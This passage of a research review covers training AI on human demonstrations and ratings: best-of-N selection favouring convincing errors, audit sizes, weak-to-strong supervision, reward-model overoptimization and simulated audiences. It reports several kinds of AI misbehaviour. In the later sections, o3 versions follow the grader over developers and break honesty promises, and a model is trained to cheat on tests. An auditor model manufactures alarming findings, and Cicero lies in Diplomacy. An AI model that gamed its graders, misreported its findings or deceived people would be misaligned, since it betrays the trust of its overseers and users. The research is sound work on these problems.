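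Selection makes errors easier for the pharmacologist to find. In the worked example, convincing errors make up 5 percent of the copy's answers and 56 percent of best-of-16's, so she needs to read far fewer of best-of-16's answers to find one. But the hospital may see excellent ratings and never ask her to check the answers.

The hospital could also lose her as an independent check if it added her verdicts to the ratings. Suppose she misses one convincing error in ten, and both she and the doctor prefer the errors she misses to right answers. These errors make up only 0.5 percent of the copy's answers, but selecting by the two experts' combined ratings returns one 8 percent of the time at N = 16 and 27 percent at N = 64, and neither expert would notice.

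The forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* gives a general argument for keeping a test out of training. In its example, someone looking for a French speaker asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it does speak French. Someone else puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say a particular phrase in French. Passers-by look up the translation, so the test no longer picks out French speakers.

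A test kept in reserve can still be too weak to help. If 1 percent of candidate systems are sound, and sound ones are twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, about 2 percent of those that pass are sound. Training new systems until one passes is also best-of-N selection, applied to whole systems instead of answers. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that some tests are more useful in training than in reserve, and that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure.

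### How many answers to audit

If a fraction e of answers are wrong, and an auditor checks n answers at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − e)^n. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e)

That is 9 answers at an error rate of 30 percent and 299 at 1 percent. The calculation assumes that the auditor can tell right answers from wrong ones. An auditor who recognizes only some of the errors has to check more answers, because only those errors count toward e.

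| Error rate | Auditor recognizes every error | Recognizes half | Recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 19 | 99 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 299 of a system's answers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all its answers contain an error of a kind the auditor recognizes. The result applies only to the system that produced the sample, and further training on ratings can make it out of date.

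Finding one error is also much easier than finding every kind. If a 5 percent error rate comes from 50 separate misconceptions, each responsible for errors in 0.1 percent of answers, an auditor who checks 59 answers has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. To have the same chance of finding an error caused by a particular misconception, the auditor would have to check 2,995 answers.

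## Experiments with demonstrators of uneven skill

A hospital would have fewer errors to audit if it chose its demonstrators well, but it may not have enough good doctors. Theorems put bounds on how much data a copy needs when its demonstrator makes random mistakes. Researchers have also tested how weaker demonstrators affect a copy in practice by training systems on demonstrations from people and models of known skill.

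### Robot operators

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) had six people steer a simulated robot arm by remote control. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. One task was to move a soda can from one bin to another, and a harder one was to pick up a square nut and fit it onto a rod. The less skilled operators took longer to finish.

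Some copies chose each movement from the current situation alone, while others also had a memory of recent steps. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Demonstrations | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from inexperienced operators | 57 | 92 | 22 | 39 |
| 100 from adequate operators | 72 | 95 | 27 | 45 |
| 100 from experienced operators | 83 | 99 | 59 | 66 |
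| 200, half experienced and half inexperienced | 76 | 100 | 47 | 73 |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 95 | 100 | 79 | 84 |

Better operators produced better copies in every column. But adding 100 poor demonstrations to 100 good ones hurt only the copies without memory. The copies with memory improved, though less than they did with 200 good demonstrations. People's movements depend partly on what they have just done, and a copy without memory has to average over the resulting differences.

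In another test, one operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can correctly and one tossing it outside the bin. A perfect copy would succeed half the time. The copies without memory succeeded in 64 percent of attempts and those with memory in 70 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each copy throughout its training and reported its best result. Two reinforcement learning methods that also used labels showing which demonstrations had succeeded did so in only 45 and 6 percent of attempts, so labeling the failures was not enough to make good use of them.

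### Chess players

A copy can also outplay everyone it learned from. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem limits copies that sample actions in proportion to how often a group of demonstrators takes them, trained three small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. The first model's games came only from players rated up to 1000, and the caps for the other two were 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of a game record, without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

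When the models almost always played their most likely move, those with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95 percent against them. When the models chose moves at random in proportion to their probabilities, they did not exceed their caps.

Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions. For the weakest model, playing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the way weak players lose, since they may play reasonably for many moves and then blunder. If different players blunder differently, no single blunder becomes the most common move.

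Zhang and colleagues prove the simplest case, with one noisy expert. The expert plays a random move with probability ρ and the best move otherwise. If there are M possible moves and only one is best, the expert plays the best move with probability

(1 − ρ) + ρ/M

and each of the others with probability ρ/M. The best move is therefore the most common for any ρ below 1. An expert who plays at random 90 percent of the time, with 20 moves to choose from, finds the best move only 14.5 percent of the time, but plays each of the others just 4.5 percent of the time. A perfect copy that always chooses the most common move never errs.

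The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because its data were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, players in the 1300 set chose from a narrower range of moves than those in the 1000 set, and the range was narrower still in the 1500 set. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. With only three models, though, it is hard to rule out that a system this small, playing without a board, can't get much beyond 1500.

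### Specialists who share misconceptions

If most demonstrators make the same mistake, choosing the most common answer preserves it. Abreu and colleagues simulated 100 experts with unrelated false beliefs. They describe a second way for a copy to do better than its demonstrators, which works if people write more about subjects they know.

Suppose eight of a hospital's ten doctors share a misconception about a kidney drug, and the other two are kidney specialists who answer correctly. If all ten write about the drug equally often, 80 percent of the answers are wrong, and an AI that copies them will most often give the wrong answer. If the specialists write 50 answers each and the others write 5 each, 100 of the 140 answers are right. The AI then answers correctly 71 percent of the time if it samples answers in proportion to how often the doctors gave them, and every time if it always gives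 the most common answer.

Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated experts who each knew only 1 or 10 percent of an invented set of facts. The copy was almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know.

A copy can also combine facts that no single demonstrator knew together. If one expert knows which town a person comes from and another knows which country the town is in, the copy might work out the person's country. This was harder, and the model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it first wrote down the intermediate step. Zhang and colleagues claim less for their chess result, which they see as the removal of errors rather than evidence of new abstract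 reasoning.

### Strong students and weak supervisors

A large language model has usually learned a great deal before anyone trains it on a particular task. It may therefore know better than its demonstrator. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by replacing the human overseer with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

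gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that just matches its supervisor scores 0 percent, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40 percent when supervisor and student were closer in size. On reward modeling for a chatbot, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

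The students did copy some errors. If a hypothetical supervisor is right on 60 percent of questions and the student agrees with it on 80 percent, they can agree on right answers for at most 60 percent. They must share mistakes on at least another 20 percent, so the student has copied at least half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues consistently found high agreement, often well above the supervisor's accuracy. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

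Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give a more direct figure for 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the same language tasks. They looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 71.9 percent of these correctly, so the supervisor's errors persisted in the other 28 percent or so. Students improved more on tasks where their mistakes initially overlapped less with the supervisor's. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, which could make such improvement harder in future.

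### Which errors a student copies

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes, not just how many. Burns and colleagues showed this with several sets of labels that had the same number of errors. The student became much more accurate than the labels when they were flipped at random, but hardly improved on them when the errors followed a pattern it could easily represent.

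Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove an exact version for a simple class of students, which fit the closest match to the labels that their internal features allow. If A is the student's mean squared error after training on correct labels, then

- supervisor's error = part the student can represent + part it can't
- student's error = A + part the student can represent

The student is more accurate than its supervisor when the part of the supervisor's error it can't represent is larger than A. Suppose A is 1. If a supervisor has an error of 9 and the student can represent only 1 of that, the student's error is 2. If a more accurate supervisor has an error of 5 and the student can represent all of it, the student's error is 6. With these numbers, the hospital would get a more accurate system by training it on the less accurate doctor.

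More training can also make the student worse. In Burns and colleagues' reward modeling task, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had finished one pass through the labels. The student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines a similar effect from adding data and cites large experiments in which more examples labeled by the weaker model eventually removed the student's advantage.

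Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, mainly because the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. When supervisor and student were close in size, the added term sometimes made results worse.

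Bias toward particular groups can remove the student's advantage over its supervisor. In a standard example, a model trained on photographs of cows mostly standing on grass has trouble recognizing a cow on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyzed what happens when such unusual cases make up a fraction η₁ of the supervisor's training data and η₂ of the examples it labels for the student. If the fractions are equal, the student always beats its supervisor given enough labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η₂ − η₁)² grows. A hospital might have this problem if a doctor trained mostly on adults labeled cases from a children's ward. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped in tests with ten pairs of image models.

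### Filtering the demonstrations

Developers can also try to discard wrong labels before training. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict, from a supervisor's internal activity, whether each of its labels was right. They then trained students on the labels the network rated most likely to be right. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions for the largest student in each of two model families.

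| | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.1% | 52.6% |
| Student before training | 73.8% | 79.4% |
| Trained on unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 86.0% |
| Trained on labels two supervisors agreed on | 76.7% | 85.1% |
| Trained on filtered labels | 80.9% | 87.1% |
| Trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 87.0% |

For OLMo 2, filtering recovered nearly all the benefit of correct labels, while unfiltered labels gave almost none. For Qwen3, unfiltered labels gave most of that benefit, even though the supervisor was right only about half the time. Keeping only the labels on which two supervisors agreed was less effective in both families, and for Qwen3 it was slightly worse than no filtering.

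The filter has to learn from correct labels, although these can come from a different set of questions. It worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. About 98 percent of the labels it kept were correct on the multiple-choice questions, but only 69 percent were correct on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

### Flawed examples in a prompt

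The quality of a model's input also matters after training. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of. This happened even when the prompt also asked for correct code, and the effect was larger in larger models.

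A good copy of many programmers should behave this way. Suppose half the programmers in the training data are careful and put bugs in 5 percent of their functions, while the other half are careless and put bugs in 40 percent. If it has seen no earlier code, a perfect copy writes a buggy function 22.5 percent of the time. After three clean functions, the author is probably careful, and the copy's error rate falls to 12 percent. After three buggy ones, the author is almost certainly careless, and the rate rises to 40 percent. Because the rate depends on the code the copy is given, a developer who measured it on clean code would underestimate it on a messy project.

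Burns and colleagues found that including a supervisor's guess in the prompt can also have a strong effect. They added a sentence giving the weak supervisor's opinion to every question and trained students on that supervisor's labels, so repeating the opinion was the easiest way to match the labels. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to 0.2 percent. Even with the reward for confidence, it fell from about 80 percent to 5 percent.

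### Tasks without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could verify the results by seeing whether the can was in the bin, checking a move with a chess engine or looking up the correct label. They also used this information to get the best performance from their copies. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose a version of each robot copy without testing it on the task, its success rate was 10 to 100 percent lower than the best version's. Burns and colleagues could recover another 15 points of the gap on language tasks by stopping training at the right moment, but they needed correct labels to find it.

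An answer key can also be wrong. In Uzunoğlu and colleagues' chess puzzles, the filter kept some moves that the key marked as mistakes, and a chess engine rated many of these above the official solutions. Replacing such moves with the official solutions made the students slightly worse. The researchers could discover this because a chess engine is more reliable than the key. When medical experts are mistaken about a question, a student that correctly disagrees with them would appear to be wrong.

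Small models may also be a poor substitute for human overseers. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had read a great deal of human writing, some of it better than anything the supervisor could produce, so they had already learned some of what they needed to answer correctly. A vision experiment reduces this worry somewhat, because students that had never trained on image labels still recovered 42 to 58 percent of the gap. The other difference is harder to test. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, and the experiments with easily copied errors suggest that such models would improve much less on their overseers.

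Comparing supervisors isn't enough to determine which one to trust. Li and Cai show this with two situations that look identical without correct labels, although the student improves on the first supervisor in only one of them. Moya and colleagues made a similar argument about training records. Audits can determine which supervisor to trust, and in Li and Cai's analysis, the number needed depends on how many independent ways the supervisors' students differ, not on the size of the system being trained.

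## Experiments with simulated evaluators

To find out whether training improves a system's outputs or only their ratings, researchers need both a rating and an independent measure of quality for a very large number of outputs. People are too slow and expensive for this, so in many experiments a model acts as the evaluator and a separate measure, often another model, stands in for true quality. The researchers then increase the optimization pressure and look for the point where the ratings and the separate measure diverge.

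### Gold and proxy reward models

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran an experiment whose design later studies followed. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one this "gold" model scored higher as the better answer. They trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on as many as 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a language model for a proxy's scores and used the gold model to score the results.

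In the hospital example, the gold model would be the doctor, and the proxy would be the reward model fitted to her choices. The design assumes the doctor is always right, so it measures only the damage from predicting her judgments badly.

As pressure increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold scores well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

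- best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The starting policy scores 0 on average. The coefficient α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the improvement wears off. For best-of-N, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 near N = 150 and falls to 0.66 at N = 60,000. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only logarithmically with N. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

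According to the formulas, best-of-N loses its whole gain at 4 times the divergence where the gold score peaks, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence for the same improvement. A KL budget that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

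Larger proxies gave better results, and α and β changed smoothly with their size. More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. Increasing the optimized language model from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which quality peaked.

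A KL penalty raised the proxy's score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty was no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what random error alone would do. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Then the share of any gain in score that is real is

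variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality. Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but never lowers quality. The fall in the gold score must therefore have another cause, such as noise with a different distribution, or errors that depend on the answer's quality.

### How much pressure the ratings can support

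Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their theoretical model, the gain in average quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

- σ is the spread of true quality among answers.
- K is the KL budget.
- M is the number of comparisons.
- p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand.

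The logarithm appears because comparisons can identify good answers only among those they cover, and the best of m draws from a bell curve improves only with √(ln m). If pM is 1,000, the limit is 3.9σ. A thousand times as many comparisons raise the limit to 5.4σ and roughly double the KL budget needed to reach it. A larger budget brings no further gain and risks optimizing for the proxy's errors.

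The researchers tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results, and it held for noisy labels and for different optimization methods. These results, from much newer models, support the early, rising part of the 2022 curves. But the gold model is again right by definition. A hospital that followed the rule could collect enough ratings to predict its doctor's ratings almost perfectly, and errors that convinced her would still get top scores.

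### Averaging several reward models

One common remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such ensembles reduced overoptimization. As with human raters, averaging helps less when the models share more errors. Suppose half of any gain in a single model's score is real. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models raises it only to 62.5 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67 percent.

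Another option is to use the lowest score instead of the average. Suppose four of five reward models give a convincing wrong answer 1.0 and the fifth gives it 0.2, while all five give a right answer 0.8. The wrong answer ranks higher by average score, 0.84 to 0.8, but lower by lowest score, 0.2 to 0.8. The drawback is that a right answer can lose if just one model mistakenly gives it a low score.

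Neither method works when all five models give the error a score of 1.0. If all five learned from the same doctor's choices, they should give that score to any error she consistently prefers, because they are trained to predict what she chooses. Combining the models can remove errors introduced by fitting each one, but not errors in the ratings.

Asking the evaluator a different question can help more. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. They first rewarded each investigation on its own, using either a score for how concerning its findings were or a pass/fail grade. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards were more robust when a judge compared two investigations of the same target.

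Comparison wasn't enough to prevent false alarms, so the researchers also had to train the auditor on targets with no planted behavior, where the right finding was that nothing was wrong. In the best setup, the auditor raised almost no false alarms, and its overall score matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model.

### Simulated buyers, voters and readers

An audience's approval is also a rating, and companies and campaigns have strong reasons to optimize for it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 invented people, who read two messages, commented on them and chose one.

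The researchers used two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, including the reasoning the model had written before that message. The second did the same but also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the new messages for problems. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem.

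| Problem | Qwen: before | Approved outputs | Plus comments | Llama: before | Approved outputs | Plus comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism in elections | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
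| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Most problems became more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and a trained model's post put the number at 80. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so it could not check them against the article.

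Relative figures make some of these changes look much larger than others. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189 percent and its populism by 12 percent, but each rise was about 3 percentage points. The smallest changes may be due to chance. If Qwen wrote one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, its rise in misrepresentation from 0.91 to 1.43 percent would be about 5 more pitches. El and Zou ran each check three times, which tests whether the judge is consistent but not whether repeating the training would give the same result.

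Llama's disinformation on social media fell under both methods, although the audience preferred the trained model's posts. Under the covariance rule, disinformation should fall if accurate posts tended to win. Llama also started with far more disinformation than Qwen, so its level could fall further. Optimizing for an audience can therefore favor falsehood in one model but not in another, even when the audience and task are the same.

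The first training method is a form of rejection sampling, so approval only determines which messages the model imitates. That selection might not explain the whole increase in disinformation. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double the frequency of any kind of message. Qwen started at 1.66 percent disinformation, so a perfect copy of the winning messages would contain at most 3.32 percent, but Qwen reached 3.97 percent. The difference is only about 7 posts in 1,024, which could be chance, or the model could have generalized from the winning posts to a looser style with more errors.

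### Checking the simulation against people

El and Zou tested one of their results on people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with comments, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, compared with 55.9 percent for the simulated buyers.

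That match is remarkably close, but it concerns which description people like, not which errors they miss. Misrepresentation in this model's pitches had risen by only 0.3 percentage points, too little to account for much of the preference. The participants could have disliked every false claim they noticed and still preferred the trained model overall. To find out whether people miss the same errors as the simulated buyers, researchers would have to show them accurate and inaccurate versions of the same pitch and see which they accept.

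A simulated buyer also never receives the product, so it can't grow suspicious after being misled, and the simulation may overstate how long an error continues to be rewarded. It never gets tired either, so the simulation may understate how many errors a tired or hurried person misses. Twenty personas played by one model also don't provide 20 independent opinions.

Simulated evaluators are much better suited to testing how a flaw in the ratings spreads than to measuring how common such flaws are among people, which requires human judges. Because researchers know the simulated evaluator's flaw and control the optimization pressure, they can show that the flaw spreads under a given kind of training.

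### Models that follow the grader

In the experiments so far, training made particular outputs more common. A system could also learn the more general rule of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this rule in OpenAI's o3.

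A model that follows its grader and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed by fine-tuning two copies of it on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behavior then showed whose preferences the model followed. The researchers used fine-tuning rather than putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognize a test.

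In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish some programming work. The table shows how often versions of o3 from two stages of its reinforcement learning broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
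| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewarded completion. Learning that honesty would be rewarded did change its behavior. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty in general.

The same trend appeared across 14 programming tasks, where the documents described harmless preferences such as a style of quotation mark. As training went on, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The model's choices changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, so it is unlikely that later versions had just become more responsive to documents in general. These versions of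 o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b after training that taught it to cheat on tests to get a higher reward. The average shift in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces grader-following.

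An overseer's mistakes spread differently when a model learns to predict what the overseer likes. A chatbot that has learned to give one wrong dose because the doctor rating it liked that answer will repeat the error on similar questions, but if it has learned to predict what she likes, it can make errors that suit her on subjects she has never rated. It can also pass an audit by predicting the auditor's standards. The experiments used automated graders, however, so it is uncertain how readily a model trained on human ratings would learn to do this.

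### Why the habit might spread

Soubki and colleagues showed that training can spread a trait that nobody rewards if the trait tends to accompany better answers. Reasoning about the grader could spread in the same way if attempts that include it tend to score higher.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post that presents a mathematical toy model, adds a reason to expect more of it as training becomes more varied. The model sorts a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on skills specific to the task. If p is the probability of the first kind, then

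average reward = p · (average when reasoning about reward) + (1 − p) · (average otherwise)

Reasoning about reward becomes more common when the first average is higher than the second. If there is only one task, the specific skill may improve fast enough to close the gap before the habit becomes common. Having many tasks favors the habit if it carries over between them. Suppose a hospital gives its chatbot 10,000 practice attempts, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. Each specific skill gets only 100 attempts, whereas a habit of guessing what the grader checks can improve with all 10,000. In simulations of the toy model, even a habit that was very rare at first prevailed if there were enough different tasks, and rarer habits required more tasks.

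The conclusion depends on the assumption that guessing what the grader wants carries over to other tasks better than honest skills do. But honest skills such as arithmetic and careful reading also help with many kinds of task, and varied training should strengthen them too. The post warns against taking the details of its model too seriously and proposes measuring the model's quantities in small language models.

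Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework Apollo Research published in December 2026, quantifies separate training pressures. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, checked it on several reinforcement learning setups. They aim to replace qualitative arguments about why a trait spreads with numbers that different groups can compare, so that developers can change the pressure responsible. For a chatbot that guesses what its grader wants, that could mean changing the tasks that reward guessing. Penalizing the visible guesses instead might only teach the chatbot to hide them.

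## Tests of honesty: copied falsehood and learned deception

When the hospital's chatbot tells a patient something false, it may be repeating a common mistaken belief, such as that antibiotics cure colds, or a lie from its training text. Imitation can produce either error. If the chatbot was optimized for approval, it may instead have learned that a certain claim pleases its raters, whether or not the claim is true. Researchers have tested for all three causes, and a test that exposes one can miss another.

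### Misconceptions copied from the web

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests language models for false beliefs copied from their training text. An imitative falsehood is a false answer that is probable given that text, so a model that copies the text more closely is more likely to produce it.

The TruthfulQA researchers began by writing questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried these on the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. Drawing on this experience, they wrote another 380 questions without testing them on the model.

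An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. One person with internet access answered 250 of the questions, 94 percent of them truthfully. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58 percent, and only 21 percent of its answers were both truthful and informative. Other prompts changed how often GPT-3's answers were truthful but had little effect on how often they were both truthful and informative. Encouraging truthfulness therefore seems to have replaced false answers mostly with uninformative ones.

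Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A larger model copies its training text more accurately, including the superstitions in it.

Lin and colleagues picked many of the questions to make the largest GPT-3 fail, which could have exaggerated this pattern. But a separate family of models that played no part in the selection showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Small models may also have benefited from giving vague answers, which count as truthful, but larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where vagueness couldn't help.

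The pattern has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from early 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably performed close to human level. Scores seemed to improve with size even in models trained only to predict text. Those models still scored well below assistants of similar general ability, which suggests that the assistants' later training, including RLHF, corrected many copied falsehoods.

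Raters could catch many of these misconceptions, such as those about the effects of cracking your knuckles, with an online search. TruthfulQA includes only questions whose answers can be supported by a public source, so it can't show whether misconceptions that the raters shared also disappeared.

Today's strongest models are far more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but TruthfulQA is no longer a good measure of how many misconceptions they repeat. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that TruthfulQA's questions have leaked into training data. The answer choices also contain clues to which one is correct. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could score 79.6 percent on the old multiple-choice version with the question hidden.

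The new version offers one true and one false answer, which removes some of the clues. Even so, *Judging by the cover* (2026) reports that a classifier using six features of an answer's style distinguishes true answers from false ones 68.9 percent of the time without seeing the question. For example, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. Removing the pairs with the strongest clues left 476 of 790 pairs and largely preserved the ranking of 14 models, so comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the scores.

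### Cicero and copied lies

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nothing binds them to their promises, and they often lie. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta built Cicero, a system that plays the game and negotiates in ordinary language. Cicero learned to write from nearly 13 million messages that people had sent in 40,408 games. A faithful copy of those players would lie about as often as they did.

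To prevent this, the developers separated planning from writing. One part of Cicero chooses moves, and a language model writes messages to match them. To train the language model, the developers had to label each human message with the moves it implied. If a player promised to support England and then attacked, labeling the promise with the attack would have taught the model to write friendly promises before attacking.

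The developers therefore used a second model to label the messages, and trained it only on cases where a lie detector classified the player as truthful about their moves. That model would label the false promise as if the player planned to give the promised support. The language model could then learn from a liar's words without learning to lie, because it learned to promise support when the plan was to give it.

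Two filters checked Cicero's messages before they were sent. One was meant to catch messages that contradicted Cicero's plan, and in a test on 1,013 messages it caught 65 percent of those it should have. The other removed messages that would weaken Cicero's position, for example by revealing an attack to its target. So although the developers had tried to stop Cicero from lying about a hostile plan, it could still conceal the plan by not mentioning it.

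Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice the human average. Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it negotiated with, but acknowledged that it occasionally contradicted its plans.

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a forum post, reviews the dispute that followed. In a 2023 survey of AI deception, Park and colleagues reported what they called premeditated deception in Cicero's games. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that it was ready to attack.

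One of Cicero's developers had said that it never intentionally backstabs but sometimes changes its mind. Park and colleagues replied that a change of mind could not explain this case, because Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise. According to the post, Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so each message could have matched a plan that lasted only a moment. Matching such a brief plan is, by the post's account, a very weak standard of honesty, since England lost out either way.

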